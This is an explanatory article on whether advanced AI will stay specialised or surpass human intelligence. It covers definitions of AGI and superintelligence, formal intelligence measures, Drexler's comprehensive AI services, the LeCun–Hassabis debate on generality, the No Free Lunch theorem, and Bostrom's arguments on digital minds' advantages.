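# Will advanced AI lack general reasoning or surpass human intelligence?

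## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to the attempt to build machines that can do what people do with their minds and to the machines themselves. The field goes back to the 1950s, and for most of its history each machine did a single job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Now a single large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, can write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Forecasters disagree about what more capable systems will be like. Some expect many specialised systems, none of them able to reason generally, while others expect machines that can reason about anything and surpass the human level. Still others deny that people and machines can be ranked on one scale.

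"Will advanced AI lack general reasoning or surpass human intelligence?" combines two separate questions, though its wording suggests a choice between rival answers. A machine that lacks general reasoning could still beat people at many things, and one able to reason about anything might do so no better than an average adult.

### Two questions and four outcomes

The question has two parts. The first is whether an AI system can reason generally, which means working out answers to many kinds of problems, including kinds that never came up in its training. The second is how good the system gets compared with people.

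Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) draw nearly the same distinction in *Position*. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates a system separately on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Breadth is not quite the same as transfer, though. A program might handle a thousand tasks only because its developers trained it on each one, and it might fail at a new one.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts transfer into degrees. Local generalisation handles new examples of a familiar task, as when a program trained on labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs correctly classifies new photographs. A car that could drive itself through situations its designers never foresaw would show broad generalisation within one domain. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and in 2019 Chollet counted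 living things as the only examples of it. A problem can be new to a program but familiar to its programmers, who may have built in the answer, so a fair test needs problems that are new to both.

Writers use different baselines when they compare AI with human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what share of them a system beats in each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The Levels of AGI framework compares machines with skilled adults instead. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists its levels: a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system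 exceeds everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), even considers a machine that equals all of humanity combined. These baselines may be far apart, so a claim that AI "surpasses people" means little unless it specifies which people.

Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes.

| | At or below the human level | Above the human level |
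|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning does not carry over** | A voice assistant such as Siri, which handles a fixed range of requests | Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 |
| **Reasoning carries over** | A machine that could enter any office job unprepared and learn it about as well as a new recruit | A machine that could enter any job unprepared and soon outdo its best practitioners, AI researchers included |

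The machines in the top row exist, and those in the bottom row are hypothetical, although people fit the bottom-left cell. Researchers disagree about whether any current system has begun to move from the top row toward the bottom one. Real systems also fall into both columns. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others.

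### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs well on a limited set of tasks but cannot transfer that ability to others. Deep Blue is the standard example. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a change in the rules of chess. Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue defeated, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. By the rough criterion in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a narrow system typically needs some human reprogramming to maintain its performance when the context changes slightly.

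Calling a system "narrow" therefore means that its skill doesn't transfer to other tasks, however high that skill is. AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman at that task. Chollet recalls that in the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need planning, learning and most of human reason to play chess well, because people use all of these when they play. Deep Blue later played chess well without them.

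Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in the broadest usage, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 as the title for a colleague's book. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term first meant a machine that could do any human task (including fixing a car), then any task a person could do at a computer, and more recently most computer tasks with economic value.

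Definitions now differ on two points, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use as the axes of a map. One is whether the system must already be able to *do* the tasks or only be able to *learn* them. The other is which tasks count. OpenAI's definition asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a matter of doing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the bar and scores a system from 0 to 100% across a set of broad abilities. The choice can decide the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a system that exceeds an educated adult wherever knowledge counts and sits near the floor on novel puzzles. A definition built on performance might admit such a system, and one built on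 learning would not. (Goldfeder and colleagues themselves would drop the term, since they regard human intelligence as specialised and "general" intelligence as an empty idea.)

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good had described a similar idea in 1965, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Both definitions require a wide margin over humans in nearly every domain, so a machine slightly better than the best human in each field would surpass human intelligence without being superintelligent.

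### Two formal definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal summary of dozens of definitions: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their model has two parties that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. Almost any game, test or job fits this form. The rewards in one environment may never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

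$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor $2^{-K}$ is there because $E$ is infinite. Equal weights on infinitely many environments would not give a finite sum, so some environments must count for more, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so success in an environment whose shortest program takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as success in one that needs 20. The justification is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue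 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. The weighting favours agents that would answer 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

An agent scores well under the formula by succeeding in many environments. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in chess but close to zero in other environments, and chess is only one term of the sum, with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by simplicity and by the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

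No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$, because no computer can calculate $K$ in general. Suppose that a 500-bit program describes some environment. To prove that no shorter program does, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A program that has produced nothing so far may still produce the right output later. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter programs, but it has no general way to prove that the latest one is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to define intelligence and see testing for it as a separate task. A smaller weakness is that the length of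 a program depends on the programming language, so a different choice of language can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Chollet objects to something else. A measure of performance gives full credit to skill however the system came by it, and developers can buy skill, either by writing the answers into a program or by training it on unlimited data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

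$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{\text{GD}_{T,C}}{\text{Priors}_T + \text{Experience}_{T,C}} \right].$$

For each task $T$ within a chosen scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability. The denominator adds the information about the task that the system started with to the relevant new information it received during training, so a system that needed less of either scores higher.

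Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures how far the test departs from the training. It is the fraction of the shortest good solution that remains unexplained given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. If the short rule had been enough for the test, GD would be zero and the task would add nothing to the score.

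If designers give a machine ready-made strategies for ten thousand games, Legg and Hutter's sum counts its winnings regardless of their source. Chollet's formula counts the strategies as priors and assigns a lower generalization difficulty (GD), because little is left for the machine to work out. Both changes lower the machine's score. Legg and Hutter also include every computable environment, whereas Chollet thinks that only tasks within human experience give a usable frame of reference. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker questions Chollet's view, granting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it is the whole of it.

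Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. He uses it as a guide for designing tests, and it led to the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems). The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the formula with a count of the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact, and compares that count with a human's.

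### How developers build present systems

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn the tokens into numbers that the network can process.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the correct token would have received a little more probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To follow progress, developers measure the model's average error on text held out of training, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, and a model that gave the correct token a probability of one in four has an error of two bits on that token.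 The network learns whatever grammar, geography or algebra helps it predict the next token, without anyone programming these in.

At this stage the model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from a second network that has learned to imitate them. In mathematics and programming, it is often enough to check automatically whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

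Much of the recent training focuses on the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. The network does a limited amount of calculation per token, but each token it writes becomes part of its input. It can therefore spread a long problem over thousands of small steps and return to an earlier one. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write chains that end in correct answers.

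A model uses a tool by writing a request in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request, for example by searching the web or running a piece of code, and adds the result to the model's input as more text. A model that repeats this loop over many steps towards a goal is an agent. The harness is the software around the model that controls its input, its memory and the actions it may take. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model, tools and harness together. They concede the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

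Chollet's definition is harder to apply to most products because their weights stay fixed after training. He considers the learning process to be the intelligent system and the frozen network it produces to be only a skill. But a frozen language model can still learn a pattern from examples in its input, so it partly fits both descriptions.

### Human cognitive limits

People who talk about AI surpassing human intelligence partly mean that it would escape the limits of a human mind. The best known limit is working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind and work on at once. Chollet gives the example of multiplying two ten-digit numbers. The method is easy, but few people can hold all the partial results in their heads. Speed is another limit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that people read and do arithmetic slowly, that both use up attention, and that people quickly lose facts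 and skills. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as only partly cognitive, because it depends on hardware as well as thinking strategies.

People read slowly, which limits how much they can take in over a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for two hours every day over sixty years would get through roughly 660 million words and forget most of them. People are also limited in how long an argument they can hold in mind. A reader of a long proof can check each step against the few before it but has to trust notes and memory for the rest, and can't consider thousands of interlocking steps all at once.

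A system passes one of these limits by reaching a high enough level of performance, and it can do so without any general reasoning, as a pocket calculator does. Some human limits are not about quantity. For example, Chollet observes that people pack shapes well in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four.

All of this describes one person working without help. Paper, computers and colleagues extend each limit, and Chollet allows that people working together can handle problems that none of them could handle alone. People also disagree about what such limits show. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk maintain that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and reply that real people have finite amounts of all three.

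## The case that advanced AI will be specialised

People who forecast specialised AI usually still expect it to be capable. In the two fullest versions of the forecast, from 2019 and 2026, machines exceed people at almost any task worth doing, but a single machine is unlikely to do all of those tasks.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the way people make AI. Researchers develop a system, and the system performs a task for a client. Drexler calls such a task a service, and services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program, for example, takes in a document, uses a limited amount of computation, returns the text in another language and stops. Most writing on superintelligence at the time assumed that it would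 arrive as a single agent that rewrites its own code, becomes more intelligent with each rewrite and ends up better than people at everything.

In Drexler's model, a specialised system has a limited task but can have far wider knowledge. He points out that a translation program could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since documents deal with all of these. Such a program might know more than any living scholar and still do nothing but translate.

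He also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but they call an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. An expert whose brain stopped forming long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two. They can pool the experience of thousands of self-driving cars, train an improved program centrally, test it, and send every car a fixed copy that learns nothing on the road.

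This separation lets Drexler describe very fast progress without a self-improving agent. He argues that advances in AI can gradually automate any human task, including whatever part of AI research people still do, and so can gradually automate all of AI research. The work divides into jobs such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and he holds that none of them requires competence at everything. Suppose one program finds a more efficient network design. Engineers use the design to train a better programming assistant, which speeds up the next search. Neither program has altered itself, but the technology has improved and can now improve faster. By 2017 researchers had automated small parts of this loop, including searches for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the options.

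Drexler argues that a collection of narrow AI services could handle tasks that no existing program covers, because creating a new service is also a task. If a fishery wanted to count salmon eggs in photographs, development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, train and test a program, and upgrade it after complaints. The finished program could do nothing but count eggs. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so he credits it to the whole pool of services, even if no single service has it. His model therefore only partly supports the view that advanced AI will lack general reasoning, since the pool as a whole is general and eventually superhuman.

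In the comments on AI researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether a pool of narrow services could do this. He asked how anyone would build a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. Past cases are few, and a new technology may not resemble them, so a program trained on examples could easily miss what matters. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but a developer who had one could also use it to replace many of the narrow services. Shah admitted that he had no detailed answer. He read the model as an extrapolation: researchers keep automating harder tasks, and hard tasks break down into easier ones. Dai's objection is serious because the service that develops new services has to handle unfamiliar problems all the time. If some of that work needs general reasoning,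 automating it means building a general reasoner.

Drexler also argues that general agents "offer no compelling value". A firm that needs a new drug can buy drug design, and gains nothing if the supplier can also write symphonies. Optimising a system for one task also tends to remove whatever doesn't help with that task. Shah illustrates this with racing cars and buses, which engineers optimise for different purposes instead of building one "generally capable vehicle". Separate parts are also easier to test, which is much of the model's appeal for safety.

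However, some buyers don't have a particular service in mind. Someone who wants to be richer would pay well for an agent that could find its own ways to make money, whereas with a set of services the buyer would have to find them. Drexler thought that people would probably build general agents unless somebody prevented it, but he claimed that comprehensive services could come first and make such agents unnecessary.

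### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, doesn't accept the human mind as a counterexample, even though one brain can learn law, carpentry and chess. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

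LeCun had called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer on the same grounds in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he repeated the point in India in February 2026, saying that people consider themselves general because they can only imagine problems they can understand.

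His favourite example is chess. A strong player has to explore a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory for it. Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed the example by arguing that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. He may be the best human player in history, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, which would explain Moravec's paradox, that chess is easy for computers and walking across a room is hard, while the opposite is true for people.

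The Carlsen example shows that people play chess badly compared with machines, not that they are narrow. Skill and breadth are separate measures, and Carlsen could also learn to cook or drive a lorry. In a related reply, Hassabis wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, so it is remarkable that they invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Our ancestors didn't survive by playing chess, so the ability to learn it must have carried over from something else.

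Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the much wider notion that Legg and Hutter defined. Hassabis's claim that a brain could in principle learn anything computable draws on Alan Turing's work. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. For every calculation a computer can do, there is a Turing machine that can do it too. Hassabis regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

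Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They argue that if brains are, people still have finite resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they don't notice the problems they can't handle.

Neither argument settles much. A 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory would also be a Turing machine in the relevant sense, yet it does nothing until someone programs it, so the ability to carry out any procedure doesn't imply the ability to discover one. The "tiny sliver" argument would rule out generality for every physical system. There are about $2^{300}$, or $2 \times 10^{90}$, pictures made of 300 black or white dots, and an arbitrary rule for sorting them into two groups has to list an answer for each picture, which takes more entries than the observable universe has atoms. No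 brain or computer could hold more than a tiny fraction of these rules. But almost all of them are patternless lists that nobody would ever want to learn, so failing to learn them doesn't matter. Generality is better judged by the range of patterned problems a system can learn, and by that measure people are far more general than a chess engine.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Hassabis conceded to LeCun that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. He was referring to the No Free Lunch theorem, on which Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case. They cite a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready for the result that no single general-purpose learning algorithm works best for every problem.

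A row of three tiles, each black or white, shows how it works. A program sees that the first tile is black and has to predict the other two. Suppose the four possible colourings of those two are equally likely. The table gives the number of correct predictions in each case.

| Prediction for tiles 2 and 3 | Truth: black, black | Truth: black, white | Truth: white, black | Truth: white, white | Average |
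|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, black | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black, white | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| white, black | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| white, white | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every predictor averages one correct tile out of two, which is no better than tossing a coin. Longer rows give the same result, since half of the possible colourings agree with whatever a program predicts for a hidden tile. More visible tiles don't help either, because when all colourings are equally likely, the visible tiles carry no information about the hidden ones.

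Now suppose that neighbouring tiles always have the same colour. "Black, black" is then right every time and "white, white" is wrong every time. There are cases in between. If each tile matches the one before it with probability $p$, a program that copies the first tile gets the second right with probability $p$. It gets the third right if both neighbouring pairs match or neither does, so its average accuracy is

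$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p + p^2 + (1-p)^2\,\right].$$

At $p = 0.5$, the case the theorem covers, this equals 50%. It is 86% at $p = 0.9$ and 100% at $p = 1$.

The theorem therefore describes a world in which the past does not help predict the future. In that world a specialist does no better than a generalist, since a program built only for tiles also averages 50%. In a world with structure, a learner does well if its assumptions fit that structure, and the same assumption can fit many tasks. Neighbouring points tend to be alike in photographs, weather maps and recordings of speech, so a single learner built to assume this has an advantage in all three.

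A specialist still has an advantage, because it needs less evidence. Suppose there is a second kind of row, in which the colours always alternate. A specialist in matching rows needs to see only one tile to complete a matching row. A generalist that has to allow for both kinds needs two tiles: if they match, it repeats the colour, and if they differ, it alternates. After that it makes no mistakes on either kind. With more kinds of row, a generalist needs to see more tiles, but the number may grow slowly, since ten black-or-white tiles can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

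So the theorem supports a modest claim, which Goldfeder and colleagues also make, that every learner needs assumptions about the kind of problem it will face. To conclude that separate tasks need separate systems, one also has to show that the tasks people care about have little structure in common, which can't be done with mathematics.

### Finite resources and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

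Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem as a point about budgets. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost nothing left for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This is really a separate argument, and it has more force. (It also applies to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Their formula gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem's assumption of equally likely cases doesn't hold there, but a finite machine still can't do well in every computable environment.)

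The budget argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of a hundred office tasks requires nine units of training in skills they all need, such as reading English, and one unit of its own. A hundred separate systems would need 1,000 units in total, while a single system that learns the common part once would need 109. If the tasks had nothing in common, the single system would also need 1,000 units, and it might perform worse, because training on one task can damage performance on another when both compete for the same weights (negative transfer). Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared structure can help, but they expect competition between tasks to matter more.

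Their best example is AlphaFold, whose developers made a dramatic advance by fitting the data, the training and the network to protein structure alone. They also see specialisation inside general models. Many large networks contain a router that sends each piece of input to only a few of many sub-networks. They describe this as breadth through repeated specialisation. That description is fair, but the sub-networks and the router learn together as parts of one model, and a user still gets a single system that handles many tasks. Specialisation is therefore a weak reason to expect many separate models if it can take place inside one.

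The paper also appeals to the difficulty of planning. With $n$ facts that can each be true or false, there are $2^n$ possible situations, and for some planning problems no known method avoids a search that becomes unmanageably large as $n$ grows. An agent specialised in one kind of environment can exploit its regularities and avoid the worst cases. That is true, but a broader agent can also exploit regularities wherever it finds them. No planner can work efficiently in every environment, but few people who expect AGI have claimed that it must.

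Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. An opponent might cite it against specialisation, but they see no conflict. They argue that future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein predictor, but that the predictor will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

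They would replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because the number of possible skills is unlimited and no fixed list of tests could cover them. They don't define what makes a task useful. Speed is also an incomplete measure, since a system with a skill already built in would appear to learn it instantly. Chollet's formula avoids this by penalising built-in knowledge.

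The paper's proposal fits poorly with its argument. A system that could adapt to surpass people at any human task would be one of the most general learners imaginable, and it would meet several of the definitions of AGI that the paper rejects. It would specialise only afterwards, when it began to work on proteins or laundry. Drexler also places the generality in the process that produces the specialists. Both proposals support the narrower prediction that the systems people use day to day will each do one kind of work, but they give little support to the idea that advanced AI will be unable to reason generally.

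### Whether generalists or specialists have won so far

Shah doubted even that narrower prediction in 2019. He agreed that services would come first, because systems with hand-designed parts are usually available sooner and need less computation. But he thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better once it becomes possible. In computer vision, for instance, engineers used to write one program to find edges, another to combine them into shapes and a third to name the object. A network trained end to end goes straight from the image to the name, and training adjusts every intermediate step to improve the final answer. Shah expected that once somebody could build a single general agent, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

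Developments since then have supported his view of the underlying technology. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the dramatic advances in narrow AI came in the preceding decade and those in general-purpose AI in the last several years. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that language models, including multimodal ones that also handle images or sound, now dominate general AI. LeCun complains of a "monoculture", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

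Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this dominance partly to momentum, since researchers share tools and benchmarks. This may well explain why laboratories keep building the same kind of network, but they could still train one such network for law and another for medicine. Leading developers mostly sell broad models instead, which suggests that the tasks have enough in common to make a single model worthwhile.

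After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Drexler returned to his 2019 report and admitted that language models were very different from anything he had foreseen. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology was translating, summarising, answering medical questions, writing code and searching the web. This breadth also weakened one of his arguments against general agents, that combining so many functions in one system would be too complicated. He now thought that such agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

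He kept the model, however. Developers still adapted general models to particular tasks through further training and written instructions, and the adapted versions were often better, cheaper or more reliable. He pointed to small single-task models that had outperformed much larger general ones. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill specialised roles, a principle his original report had lacked. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones.

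Products built on language models do resemble his services in many ways. A model that has to multiply two long numbers can hand them to a code runner, a narrow tool that makes no arithmetic errors. An agent working on a large program can start more copies of the model as sub-agents, give each one a piece of the work and a limit on how much text it can produce, and then combine the results. Each assignment is bounded in scope, resources and time. Companies also add restrictions. A bank, for example, can instruct its customer assistant to discuss only banking and give it access only to account records.

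But the bank's assistant is still a general model. If the bank replaced a page of instructions, the same model could debug code or draft a contract. Sub-agents also often share one set of weights and differ only in the instructions the main agent gives them. A narrow system like Deep Blue can't apply its skill to another task, whereas these models can but have been instructed not to. Drexler largely predicted how companies would divide up the work, but he was largely wrong to expect narrow systems to do it.

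Specialised systems persist where a task shares little with ordinary text, as with protein structure, or where cost matters most, as with small models that handle one high-volume job. LeCun is betting on many more. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in physical surroundings, because he considers language models a poor route to that kind of understanding. Observer lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care among the intended uses. If world models succeed there, specialised systems will have regained some importance, though LeCun also hopes that world models will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", which would make them a different kind of general system.

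One reason Shah gave in 2019 for taking the services model seriously may no longer hold. Machine learning seemed very good at learning tasks and very bad at learning explicit reasoning, so he imagined developers compensating with good simulators, more data, or by trying many designs and keeping the best one. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of thought. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, developers will soon have the general-purpose reasoner that Dai described, and fewer reasons to build a separate system for each new task.

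## The case that machine intelligence will pass the human level

People who expect machines to pass the human level see nothing special about that level. Bostrom wrote in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence* that human brain power is not a constant of nature like the speed of light.

### Why the human level may be no ceiling

The argument has no standard form, but Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers and the researcher Kaj Sotala supply its parts:

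1. The brain is a physical system, and people can build machines that equal it.
2. Much of what limits human thought comes from biology: the size of the skull, the energy a body can spare, slow nerve signals and a single lifetime of learning.
3. Machines escape these limits, because engineers can enlarge them, speed them up, copy them and pool what they learn.
4. Removing the limits makes a mind substantially more capable.
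5. Somebody will remove them, unless a disaster, a ban or a change of heart gets in the way.

If all five are true, machines will pass the human level.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends the first premise in two ways. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to produce it much faster. The brain also looks like a machine whose parts obey physical laws, and a close enough simulation of those parts would behave as the person does. Philosophers have objected that a simulation might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He can't rule out that human thought depends on a non-physical process that would be hard to copy, but he sees little evidence for one.

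Whether machines pass the human level also depends on the method that gets them there. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not qualify, because past a certain point a better copy is more faithful to the brain but no more intelligent. Machine learning does qualify, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. An opponent could still argue that humans are at a limit, either because nothing can be more intelligent or because there is no easy way to improve on minds like ours. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. The second is harder to dismiss for language models, which learn first from human writing and might run out of better examples. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this problem, because it rewards a correct answer even if no person has ever reached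 it that way.

Bostrom's 2014 book, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, gives figures for the second and third premises. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels about two and a half million times faster.

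Slow nerve signals limit how large a brain can be and still work as one unit. If a signal has to cross the brain and return within ten milliseconds, it can travel at most 60 centimetres in the five milliseconds it has each way. A sphere that wide holds about 110 litres. A human brain takes up about 1.4 litres, roughly an eightieth of that, because the skull and the body's energy supply limit its growth first. Under the same ten-millisecond rule, an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

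These ratios don't predict how much better a machine would think. A processor needs many clock cycles to imitate one round of firing in a network of neurons, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. Greater size doesn't guarantee greater intelligence either. By his figures, a human brain is about three and a half times as big as a chimpanzee's but a fifth as big as a sperm whale's.

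The advantages of being software look more robust. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a child needs two or three decades before she can do productive work, and costs American parents over $200,000 in her first eighteen years. A finished program needs only a computer to run on, and every copy starts with all the original's knowledge. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their memories every hour. Language models with fixed weights can't do that directly, but a developer can collect records of what many copies have done and train the next version on them, much as the self-driving cars in Drexler's example pool their experience.

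Better programs can also raise performance on the same hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. One is *speed* superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. Engineers could create one by moving a program of ordinary human ability to faster hardware. The quality of its thinking would not improve, so it would keep the same blind spots. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost to stand still. Sotala calculates that even a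 10% speed advantage is worth more than an extra month every year.

A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, none of which has to be quicker or cleverer than a person. It grows when it gains members or organises them better. Such a system does well at work that splits into parts, like checking ten thousand contracts, and badly at work in which each step depends on the last. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on this. If $n$ workers can share a fraction $f$ of a task and one worker has to do the rest in order, the group finishes faster than a single worker by a factor of

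$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

If 95% of a task can be divided among workers, a thousand workers finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Sotala adds that a large group can often take on a bigger version of the problem instead of finishing the original sooner.

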